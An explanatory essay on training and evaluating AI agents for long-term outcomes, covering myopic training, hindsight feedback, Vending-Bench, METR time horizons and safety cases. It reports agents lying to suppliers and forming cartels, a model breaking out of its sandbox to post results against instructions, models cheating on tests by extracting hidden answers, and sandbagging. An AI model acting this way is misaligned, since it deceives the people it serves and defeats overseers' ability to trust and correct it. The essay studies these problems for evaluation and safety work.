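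They also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a story made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. With an outer loop that selected for accurate click predictions, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop increased these changes only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced them among less accurate ones. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations changed users, it shows that selection can amplify such changes, but not how large they are on a real platform.

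Choosing product versions by monthly retention has the same structure, although Krueger and colleagues did not test that case. A company might train 20 versions of a chatbot, each only on users' ratings of single replies. By chance, one version might tend to leave jobs half finished, which slightly lowers its ratings but brings users back the next day. Continued training on ratings would gradually remove this habit. But the company might give each version to a different group of users for a month, keep the one with the highest retention and build the next 20 from it. The habit would then survive and spread, even though the company never rewarded a reply for bringing users back.

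The effect should be weaker when there is less selection. An odd habit has far fewer chances to spread at a company that picks one of three versions twice a year than in an automated system that compares hundreds every week. Staff may also notice that a version leaves jobs half-finished and reject it, whereas the outer loop in the experiments selected versions only by score.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. In the game and the prediction task, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten ranked after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the recommender simulation.

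For the chatbot company, the equivalent would be to assign each user to a different version every day. No version would then get special credit for having changed its own users. But the company would also lose the ability to detect when a version slowly drives people away. Long-running experiments at YouTube and Facebook exposed the harm from clickbait by detecting this kind of effect. Selecting on retention brings back a long horizon, and with it the ability to account for slow harm.

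### Why a myopically trained agent might still plan

Myopic training is a way of rewarding an agent, and it doesn't determine how the agent makes decisions. The 2021 essay *Open Problems with Myopia* stresses that such training may produce an agent that thinks myopically but doesn't guarantee it, and that nobody has yet defined myopic thinking precisely.

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic of the approach, argued that the difference between myopic and ordinary training is smaller than it looks. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's score for action a in situation s, including its expected later value. A developer can turn these scores into a reward for ordinary RL by subtracting the best score available in the next situation, s′:

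R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. An agent that counts later rewards adds the subtracted amount back, so it ranks the actions as the overseer did. For example, on the first of the office assistant's ten days, with γ = 1, the overseer scores the quick fix at 1 and the durable fix at 8. The best score available on the second day is 7 after a quick fix and 8 after a durable one, so the new rewards are 1 − 7 = −6 and 8 − 8 = 0. Adding back the 7 and the 8 gives the original scores of 1 and 8.

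The same behaviour is therefore best under both methods, and so is any way of thinking that leads to it. If the overseer approves of actions because they will be useful next month, an agent that can work out which actions those are will earn more approval. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith judges that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. If this judgement, which is not an experimental result, is correct, MONA's far-sighted approval carries some of this risk.

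Defenders of myopic training accept that it won't necessarily make an agent think short-term. They argue that people make less dangerous mistakes when approving actions than when defining rewards. If a reward is slightly wrong, an agent with a long horizon can look for situations in which the error earns it a high reward. With approval, the overseer would have to approve each step of a harmful plan, and most people would stop once they saw what it was leading to. The conversion formula doesn't refute this argument, because it starts from scores that the overseer has already produced.

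The critics reply that the approvals aren't independent, since one misled overseer may approve every step. Ngo's example is an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer has to predict the rest of the novel to decide whether the first paragraph is a good start. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives a version in which an overseer who reads the propaganda is persuaded and approves, while one who doesn't read it can't judge what effect the book will have. If overseers reject whatever they can't judge, the agent is limited to actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

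The loan test with the frozen model supports part of this argument, because trying to predict how an action would turn out is what allowed the manipulation. But in MONA's main two-step experiments, the rater could assess a test case or a rewritten application without predicting everything that followed. For longer tasks, the disagreement is about whether an overseer can recognise a good step without predicting its consequences. If the overseer can't, approval good enough to train a capable agent may also be vulnerable to the manipulation it was meant to prevent. One way to avoid this is to train the agent to imitate what the overseer would do, so that nobody scores the agent's own actions by their expected effects, but Ngo doubted that agents trained this way would be competitive.

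### Reasons to give up reward now

*Open Problems with Myopia* also asks whether an agent that cares only about its present reward could still act for the future. Its example is a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more reward later. The essay treats this as a simple model of an agent that behaves well in training so that it can do something else afterwards.

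The agent in the previous episode probably reasons the same way as the present one. If both press, the present agent gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if both hold back, it gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's choice may therefore hold back for its own immediate benefit.

An agent may also be unsure where it is in the sequence. Suppose pressing the button gains an agent 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. If an agent thinks there is a probability p that it has already passed that step, it expects to lose 10p points by pressing, so it holds back if p is above 10%. Similarly, an agent that can't tell whether it is still in training might behave deceptively because it expects to gain more than it loses.

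In a stranger case, an agent chooses between two buttons. One gives it 1 point and ends the sequence of agents. The other takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the agent before it. The agent might suspect that its predecessor let it exist only because the predecessor expected to receive those 10 points, and so choose the second button.

Finally, an agent that cares only about the present can still have the wrong goal. An agent whose immediate goal is to avoid the button will never press it, however myopic it is.

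The first three cases need an agent that reasons about copies of itself or about its own place in a sequence, and the essay reports no experiment in which an agent did so. Ordinary training should also work against these cases. Pressing the button earns the agent 1 point more in that episode than holding back, so training on that reward makes pressing more likely. A later comment under the essay makes this argument for similar dilemmas, but adds that selection among whole agents, as in the work of Krueger and colleagues, could favour cooperation instead.

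The essay proposes building agents that can't reason in these ways, for example by making them always defect against copies of themselves. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, another 2021 essay, describes the problems as fairly easy to solve and offers a decision rule called LCDT as proof that a solution exists. It acknowledges that the rule needs a built-in definition of what counts as an agent, and says the final solution will probably look different.

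### Testing the agent instead of the objective

One test by Krueger and colleagues clearly shows that a learner with a myopic objective can still behave non-myopically. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, although defecting always gave a higher immediate reward.

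The learner usually repeated its previous choice, so its experience of defecting came largely from stretches of defection, where the reward is −0.5 a step, and its experience of cooperating from stretches of cooperation, where the reward is 0. This could make the two actions look about equally good. The learner couldn't plan, since it stored only an estimate for each of two actions. An agent can therefore act in ways that serve the future without planning, and setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

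Language models are harder to test because they often need to look ahead just to do well now. To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate the next word. This foresight doesn't lower its current score, so a test for non-myopic behaviour has to make the model choose between a better score now and a better one later.

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to pick option A or B at random, and option B is an insult. If the chatbot favours A, it may be looking ahead to avoid having to write the insult later. But a model that chooses each word without looking ahead could also favour A, because the letter B appears beside the insult in the question and the model could have learned to avoid letters that appear beside insults. The tester would learn more by comparing questions that ask only for the letter with questions that also ask the chatbot to repeat the chosen text. If the chatbot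 avoids B more strongly when it would have to write out the insult, looking ahead becomes the more likely explanation.

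## Should feedback come before the outcome or after it?

MONA has an overseer judge each action before anyone has seen its results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recommends nearly the opposite, which is to simulate what a chatbot's answer would lead to and show the result to a rater before asking for a rating. This form of hindsight feedback, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), is meant to correct the kind of approval training that preceded the GPT-4o rollback, in which users rate a reply before they can know how good it is.

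### How hindsight simulation works

A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out, and most of the information behind that prediction came from the chatbot. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish two estimates of U, which stands for how well things eventually go for the user:

foresight value = E[U], given what the user believes after the conversation

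hindsight value = E[U], given what a separate model of the world predicts

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic, however good or bad the product is, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value as long as the world model doesn't take the conversation as input. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the chatbot's own model supplies the simulated outcomes, because the errors in those outcomes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

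In their main setting, an online shop, the procedure has four steps:

1. A simulated shopper with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the shopper can't.
2. The shopper chooses one of the products or decides to buy nothing.
3. The world model reports the result, for example that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
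4. The shopper compares this experience with another one and says which was better. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like those in the preferred conversation.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. With invented ratings, an AI agent that says so gets 3 out of 5, because the shopper leaves with nothing. An agent that falsely promises 8K gets 5 at first, but 1 after the shopper learns the truth. Training on these ratings favours the honest answer only if they are collected after the shopper learns the truth.

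Liang and colleagues trained small language models in both ways, with a larger model playing the shopper and the world model. They scored each outcome by its true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable one, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $500 when a $400 product would have met the requirement therefore scored 0.8. Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, so the simulated shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. Under hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

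### The test with real people

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of ten shopping tasks. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on simulated hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and the buyers then chose whether to keep or return their item.

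| Measure | Immediate ratings | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company comparing the chatbots on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

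A hundred people used each chatbot, but they were reacting to replies that the researchers had prepared in advance for only ten tasks. Liang and colleagues report a consistent advantage for hindsight training across the tasks, but ten is a small sample of conversations. Participants were not spending their own money on something they needed. The delay was also artificial, since they learned the outcome within minutes, and the outcome was a single fact.

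People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so their feedback would not reveal whether a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good product. The researchers also tested a fuller version of hindsight in simulation, which can cover such cases, but real customers seldom find out about products they didn't buy.

Training on simulated hindsight in the shopping task also slightly improved honesty on other tasks. The average score on a standard set of tests for hallucination (making things up) was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on simulated hindsight. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

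### What each kind of feedback misses

Farquhar and colleagues replied to this work in the MONA paper. They point out that sycophancy is a single-step hack, which MONA does not try to prevent. They also point out that hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step hacks, citing the loan test in which approval depended on the outcome. They think it would be safer, for future systems more capable than people, to collect feedback in advance and use other methods against single-step hacks.

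In the office example, the two kinds of feedback fail on different actions. The table gives the value of three actions on the first of ten days, as judged by a rater who later sees all ten recorded scores and by an overseer who expects no later effects.

| Action on day one | Real value | Rater who sees the recorded scores | Overseer who expects no later effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 1 | 1 | 10 |
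| Durable fix | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Adjust the satisfaction form | −1 | 17 | −1 |

The rater correctly prefers the durable fix but would reward the agent for adjusting the form. The overseer would object to adjusting the form but prefers the quick fix. To avoid these mistakes, the overseer would have to foresee the harm from quick fixes, and the rater would have to find out why the scores had gone up. Neither kind of feedback supplies the knowledge they would need.

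Hindsight worked in the shopping experiment partly because the chatbot couldn't change the outcome that the rater saw, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. There is little reason to avoid hindsight when a chatbot gives one answer and can't influence the result. Its risks are harder to justify when an agent works through many steps and an overseer can tell whether each one is sensible.

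The two remedies conflict when an overseer can't predict an action's consequences and the agent can influence how people later measure them. Suppose an agent manages someone's savings for a year and also writes the quarterly statements. The client can judge each investment in advance, relying on the agent's forecasts, or a year later, relying on figures the agent prepared. The client could avoid much of the second problem by getting the figures from the bank. The safety of feedback after the outcome therefore depends largely on who controls the evidence.

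Simulation protects against only some manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. It can still exploit the simulator's mistakes. If a simulator wrongly assumes that extended warranties always pay out, a shopping chatbot will learn to recommend them, even if the simulator is kept away from the conversation so that the chatbot can't influence it.

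The intermediate horizons that Farquhar and colleagues tried in Camera Dropbox are a compromise between the two remedies. The agent learns from the real rewards over the next few steps and from an overseer's approval for everything after that, so it can still learn any hack that increases its reward within those steps.

### Updating a forecast while the outcome arrives

Many outcomes arrive gradually, so developers can learn from partial results instead of relying on an immediate rating or waiting for the full outcome. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to two months later, but a newly released podcast has no two-month record. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about the ones it chooses. The reward is a listener's average engagement with a recommended podcast over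 60 days.

The method begins with a belief about each new podcast, based on how earlier podcasts did over the full 60 days. The belief has a mean and a measure of uncertainty. As each day's listening data arrive, the method updates both. In a simplified version, if the current belief has mean m and variance v, and new data point to a value x with error variance e, then

new mean = (m/v + x/e) / (1/v + 1/e)

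new variance = 1 / (1/v + 1/e)

The more reliable figure therefore gets more weight, and the uncertainty shrinks with every update. Here is an example with invented numbers, where the outcome is the number of days out of 60 on which a listener plays the podcast:

| Stage | What the new data suggest | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No data yet | 10 days, variance 16 |
| After one week | 18 days, error variance 16 | 14 days, variance 8 |
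| After three weeks | 11 days, error variance 4 | 12 days, variance 2.7 |

The podcast had a strong first week, but many listeners then lost interest. An algorithm that used only the first week's data would have predicted 18 days of listening, while one that waited for the final result would have learned nothing yet. The actual method tracks more than 50 daily measurements and accounts for the correlations between them, since someone who listened a lot in the first week is likely to listen in the third week too.

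The algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a random value from its belief about each podcast and recommends the one with the highest value. Suppose the only alternative is an established podcast with an estimate of 13 days and a variance of 0.25. The new podcast would win about 23% of the draws at release, 64% after one week and 28% after three weeks. The algorithm therefore gives uncertain podcasts some chances to do well, but doesn't commit to them because of a good first week alone.

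Adding listeners can't remove all the uncertainty, because even if data from a million people accurately measure a podcast's first week, the podcast could still lose its audience in the second month. Zhang and colleagues prove that the benefit of their method depends on how informative the partial data are about the final result. If the partial data are uninformative, the method's guarantee is no better than the usual one for an algorithm that waits for the final result.

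At Spotify, the full result for each recommendation arrives after 60 days. In an A/B test there, a recommender that used the partial results available before then did significantly better than one that didn't. Zhang and colleagues report large benefits and say the idea is now a core part of a recommender serving hundreds of millions of people. The result supports using early data as a provisional forecast that later data can correct. A surrogate index also forecasts a later outcome, but its errors can go unnoticed if nobody checks that outcome.

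If podcast makers learned to produce gripping first episodes and weak later ones, the past relation between early and late listening would still mislead the algorithm until enough of the later data came in. The method would also miss any harm that appeared after 60 days or did not reduce listening.

### Rewarding an agent for return visits

Zhang and colleagues model every recommendation as going to a different listener. The algorithm learns which podcasts hold people's interest, and it is not rewarded for changing a listener in a way that makes later recommendations more successful. It may still favour a podcast that uses cliffhangers to keep people listening, but it is not rewarded for planning a sequence of recommendations that has the same effect.

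Suppose a recommender is trained by ordinary RL and earns 1 point each day the user comes back. Training then credits every earlier recommendation that made a return more likely. The recommender could learn that people tire of hearing similar podcasts in a row, which an algorithm that judges each recommendation separately would find hard to discover. It could also learn to hide the last episode of a series until the next day.

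For example, a listener who hears the last episode tonight might have a 60% chance of returning tomorrow, compared with 90% if the recommender holds it back. The delay gains 0.3 visits on average. If it also annoys listeners so much that they make over 0.3 fewer visits on average in the following weeks, a recommender with a long enough horizon will learn not to delay the episode. If they are annoyed but keep coming back, it will learn to delay the episode even with a longer horizon.

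According to Zhang and colleagues, existing RL methods of this kind are also a poor fit for new podcasts, because they mostly learn from large sets of past data in which the system has already tried each action many times. Yang and colleagues (2024), whose work they discuss, take a third approach, rewarding an algorithm according to a forecast of customer retention built from short-term results. This avoids the wait, but assumes that the short-term results are perfect surrogates for retention.

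### A year's profit can still be a proxy

Vending-Bench tests whether a late result is enough to judge an agent. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives a language model a simulated vending-machine business to run. The original paper, *Vending-Bench* (2025), covered "long-term coherence", the ability to keep working sensibly over a long period. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is simple, but agents often got worse as the run went on.

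Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and deals with complaints. Suppliers may try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the final balance is a very late metric by the standards of AI testing.

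Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how several models earned their scores. The balances below are averages from runs in which each model worked alone, but some of the conduct comes from Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
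| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never joined a cartel |

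In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false figure, about 26% below what Opus had been paying, so the lie helped the score. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up, so the lies it counted were not just lapses of memory.

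The final balance shows none of this. Astra earned the most without lying, so a high score doesn't require misconduct, but a model that made $14,000 dishonestly would get the same score as one that made it honestly. Comparing versions of the same model doesn't solve the problem either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. Opus 5.5 likewise stopped forming cartels and earned less than Opus 5. A developer who chose between versions by final balance would have kept the worse-behaved one both times.

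These models were following a prompt that told them to care only about the balance, and Andon Labs does not report that anyone had trained them on this score. The results show how agents pursue a late metric when a prompt gives them one. Training on the balance would also make any lie that lowered costs more likely. The score is still a reasonable measure of what the benchmark was designed to test. An agent that earns $14,000 has clearly managed to run a business for a year, but that doesn't mean a shop owner should hire it.

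The balance leaves out costs to other people, such as customers who never got their refunds, and anything that happens after the last day. Because unsold stock adds nothing to the balance, an agent does best by letting the machine run empty as the year ends, even though an owner who planned to stay in business would want it full. The office assistant similarly did best by using quick fixes on its last two days.

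Andon Labs discovered the misconduct by reading the agents' reasoning, notes and emails. A longer simulation might have exposed some of it, for instance if suppliers had told each other about their dealings with the agent and stopped doing business with it, but only if the designers had built in such consequences. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a larger simulated vending business, also observes that final results alone do little to explain why agents succeed or fail.

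Replacing simulated money with real money doesn't remove the problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses and compete on profit. At one point it listed 15 businesses, which had made 12 sales between them and had all lost money. The business with the smallest loss, $18, had sold nothing, while another had made four sales and lost $177. Profit will be informative if some of these businesses succeed, but at that stage it mainly showed which agents had spent the least.

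### Comparing the kinds of feedback

The table compares four ways of giving an agent feedback about the long term.

| Feedback | Delay | Main source of error | Opening for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overseer's forecast | As long as the judgement takes | The overseer misses a consequence or rejects a good plan they don't understand | The agent makes an action look more promising than it is |
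| Simulated hindsight | As long as the simulation takes | The simulator gets consequences wrong or leaves them out | The agent exploits the simulator's mistakes or tampers with a score inside it |
| A forecast updated with partial results | Days for the first update, months for the full result | The past relation between early and late results no longer holds | The agent raises the early results, until later ones correct the forecast |
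| The real outcome | Weeks to years | Chance, other causes and anything nobody measured | The agent influences the records or the people who report the outcome |

A team training a coding agent could get feedback on a patch in four ways. It could ask a maintainer to predict how easy the patch will be to build on. It could have other agents attempt several future changes in a copy of the project and show the maintainer the results. It could start with a forecast and revise it as bug reports came in, or it could wait a year and count the hours people had spent on repairs. The simulated changes would probably catch problems that the maintainer overlooked, but they would favour code that agents find easy to extend, which people may not find easy to read. Bug reports would reflect real use, but an agent that also managed the error logs could reduce the number of reports by recording fewer errors.

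The team could also base the agent's reward only on the maintainer's forecasts and use the later results to check whether those forecasts were accurate. MONA restricts what goes into the reward, so a developer can still measure outcomes for other purposes. If the maintainer had repeatedly underestimated the problems caused by duplicated code, they could see this in the later results and judge the next patches more strictly. But the maintainer would have to understand why a patch had turned out well. If they learned to approve whatever had preceded a fall in bug reports, they might approve changes that switched off the error logs.

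## What can an assessor conclude from short-term results alone?

An assessor deciding whether a company should release an agent will usually have the agent's test scores but not its long-term outcomes. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies justify such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how AI developers could use safety cases.

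If a safety case relies on short-term scores, part of it has to lead from those scores to acceptable later outcomes. That part needs four claims:

1. The assessor measured the metric correctly.
2. The metric predicted the long-term outcome for earlier systems.
3. It still predicts the outcome for this system.
4. The agent has not acted on the measurement itself.

If an assessor is 90% sure of each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, they should be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴). If any claim is false, the agent may still turn out well, but its short-term scores are no longer a good reason to expect that.

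### The measurement and its track record

In the earlier example of a company whose agent handles support tickets, the short-term metric is the share of tickets closed within a day. The company can check that it measured this rate correctly by recounting a sample by hand and making sure the sample is large enough to rule out luck. The measurement would be wrong if, for example, the software counted a ticket as closed whenever a customer gave up and stopped replying. Experienced evaluators make mistakes too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates of what AI agents can do.

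Because of the surrogate paradox, the company can support the second claim only by comparing several past versions of the agent and showing that those with higher closure rates also fixed more faults permanently. A version with a higher closure rate but fewer permanent fixes would count against the claim, as would a gap like the one METR found between passing tests and satisfying maintainers.

Even a good track record may not carry over to a new system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety-case practices from aviation and nuclear engineering rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which AI systems lack.

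OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which past experience misled the company. Its earlier models usually gave up when they met the limits of their sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, but a new model built to work alone for very long periods often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, while the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

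The best evidence that a metric still works for a new system comes from that system's use. OpenAI built new tests from failures it had seen, and reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It gives no figures, so an outsider can't tell how closely test results and behaviour were related.

### An agent that acts on the measurement

An assessor can look for gaming of the measurement by reading the agent's actions and written reasoning, and by checking whether its work also passes tests it could not have accessed. If the agent did game the measurement, the size of the error may be impossible to determine, as METR found with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

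METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model would complete half the time. It measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent works, and it is unrelated to the horizon used in training. METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, with six attempts at each. It then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

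METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

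| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, of which three succeed honestly, four involve cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the assessor discards those attempts (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. On these tasks alone, its time horizon would be below, exactly or above eight hours, respectively.

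METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. Its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, so the two higher estimates and much of the interval around the lowest are unreliable. Discarding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, because it would have counted any it missed as honest success.

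The right scoring rule also depends on what the assessor wants to know. A customer who needs working software should count cheating as failure, because the work is not done. An assessor who wants to know whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous could underestimate it under that rule, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this on other test results that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

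Even without cheating, a time horizon would support only a narrow conclusion. METR measures it on self-contained tasks that a program can score, and agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. The same method gives time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks, according to a METR staff member's note on the measure's limits (2026).

Showing that an agent has not gamed a measurement is harder than showing that it has. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's choice not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would give a model a reason to hide its intentions.

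An assessor could test how well reviewers detect cheating by planting known cheats among the agent's attempts. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted cheats, a low count of real ones is stronger evidence that the agent rarely cheats than if they catch only 10. But the agent's own cheats may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

Gaming can also push a score down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, uses the term "sandbagging" for when a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real conditions. A model that hides a dangerous ability gets a reassuring result, so the framework recommends either bringing out the ability or assuming a conservative upper limit for it.

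### How many cases must reach the end?

The alternative to relying on these claims is to wait for the outcomes. Suppose the support company fears that its agent sometimes damages a customer's backups while fixing something else, and it checks the backups 90 days after each ticket. If the true rate of damage is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, np must be about 3, so

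upper bound ≈ 3/n

If the company finds no damage in 300 cases, it can put the rate of damage below 1% with 95% confidence. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 cases without damage. If one case shows damage, the 1% bound requires about 470 cases instead of 300.

The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 tickets come from 30 customers, and an agent that damages one of a customer's backups tends to damage them all, the sample is closer to 30 cases and the bound is closer to 10%.

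At 10 tickets a day, a company needs 30 days to collect 300 tickets, and the last one reaches its 90-day check on day 120. A company with 100 tickets a day would collect 300 in three days but still wait until day 93. More users can shorten the collection period but not the 90-day wait for each ticket. The bound also covers only damage that the 90-day check can find.

OpenAI reports that it saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to its long-running model. That is encouraging, but OpenAI does not give the number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

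### When a new model arrives first

Suppose the support company replaces its model every 60 days and is ready to release the third version at the end of day 120. The 300 tickets from the first version's first 30 days have now passed their 90-day checks, so the company has its 1% bound, but for a model it retired two months earlier. None of the second version's tickets has reached its 90-day check, and the third version has not handled any tickets. At this pace, each version will be replaced before any of its tickets reaches the 90-day check.

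Combining results from different versions doesn't solve the problem. If the company has 200 clean cases from an old version and 100 from a new one, the new version's cases alone give a bound of 3%. To use all 300 cases and claim 1% for the new version, the company has to assume that it is at least as safe as the old one, which is what the company was trying to find out.

A newer version of an agent can be worse than the previous one, and even a perfect record for the previous version would not reveal the new problems. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that the commentator Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission.

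OpenAI found both problems in internal tests, so early results were enough to reject the model. Deceiving a user in a test is a reason not to release a model, whatever happens months later. But the value of a good test result depends on how well it predicts later outcomes.

A company that keeps replacing its models can still learn from the old ones by recording a forecast for each version at release, following that version's cases to the end after retiring it, and checking how often the forecasts were right. Each replacement then tests once whether the metric still predicts outcomes after a change of model. This evidence builds up slowly. Ten replacements would take 600 days at this pace, and even if none brought a bad surprise, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one at the next replacement would still be about 26%.

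### Guidance on delayed outcomes

Published guidance gives little help with choosing a follow-up period. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects safety cases to combine experiments, theoretical arguments, failed attempts to break the safety measures, and evidence about how people will use the system. Its introduction to this work does not discuss outcomes that take months to appear. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system. They list how far test results generalise as an open problem, but they don't mention delayed outcomes either.

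AISI tests models after release and has proposed testing at intervals over a system's whole life. Repeated tests can show that a model has changed, but to learn what became of the work it did six months ago, someone has to go back and look at that work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) comes closer to the problem by suggesting that assessors might update their confidence in a safety case using safety indicators collected after deployment, but it leaves the method to future work.

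The monitoring OpenAI describes is mostly for faster events. After the problems with its long-running model, the company began to review whole sequences of actions, which may last for weeks, and to pause suspicious sessions. For its most capable models, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Such monitoring could detect an agent breaking out of its sandbox, but it isn't designed to detect that last year's patches have become hard to maintain.

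In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier RL training run continues, and set full safety cases as a long-term aim. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* notes that these guidelines do not cover deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to the public, and was monitoring its frontier models in most deployments.

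A regular review would give a developer a chance to check outcomes that take longer to appear. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. Blockport mentions changes in a model's capabilities and new integrations that increase risk as reasons for an update, but not results from earlier use.

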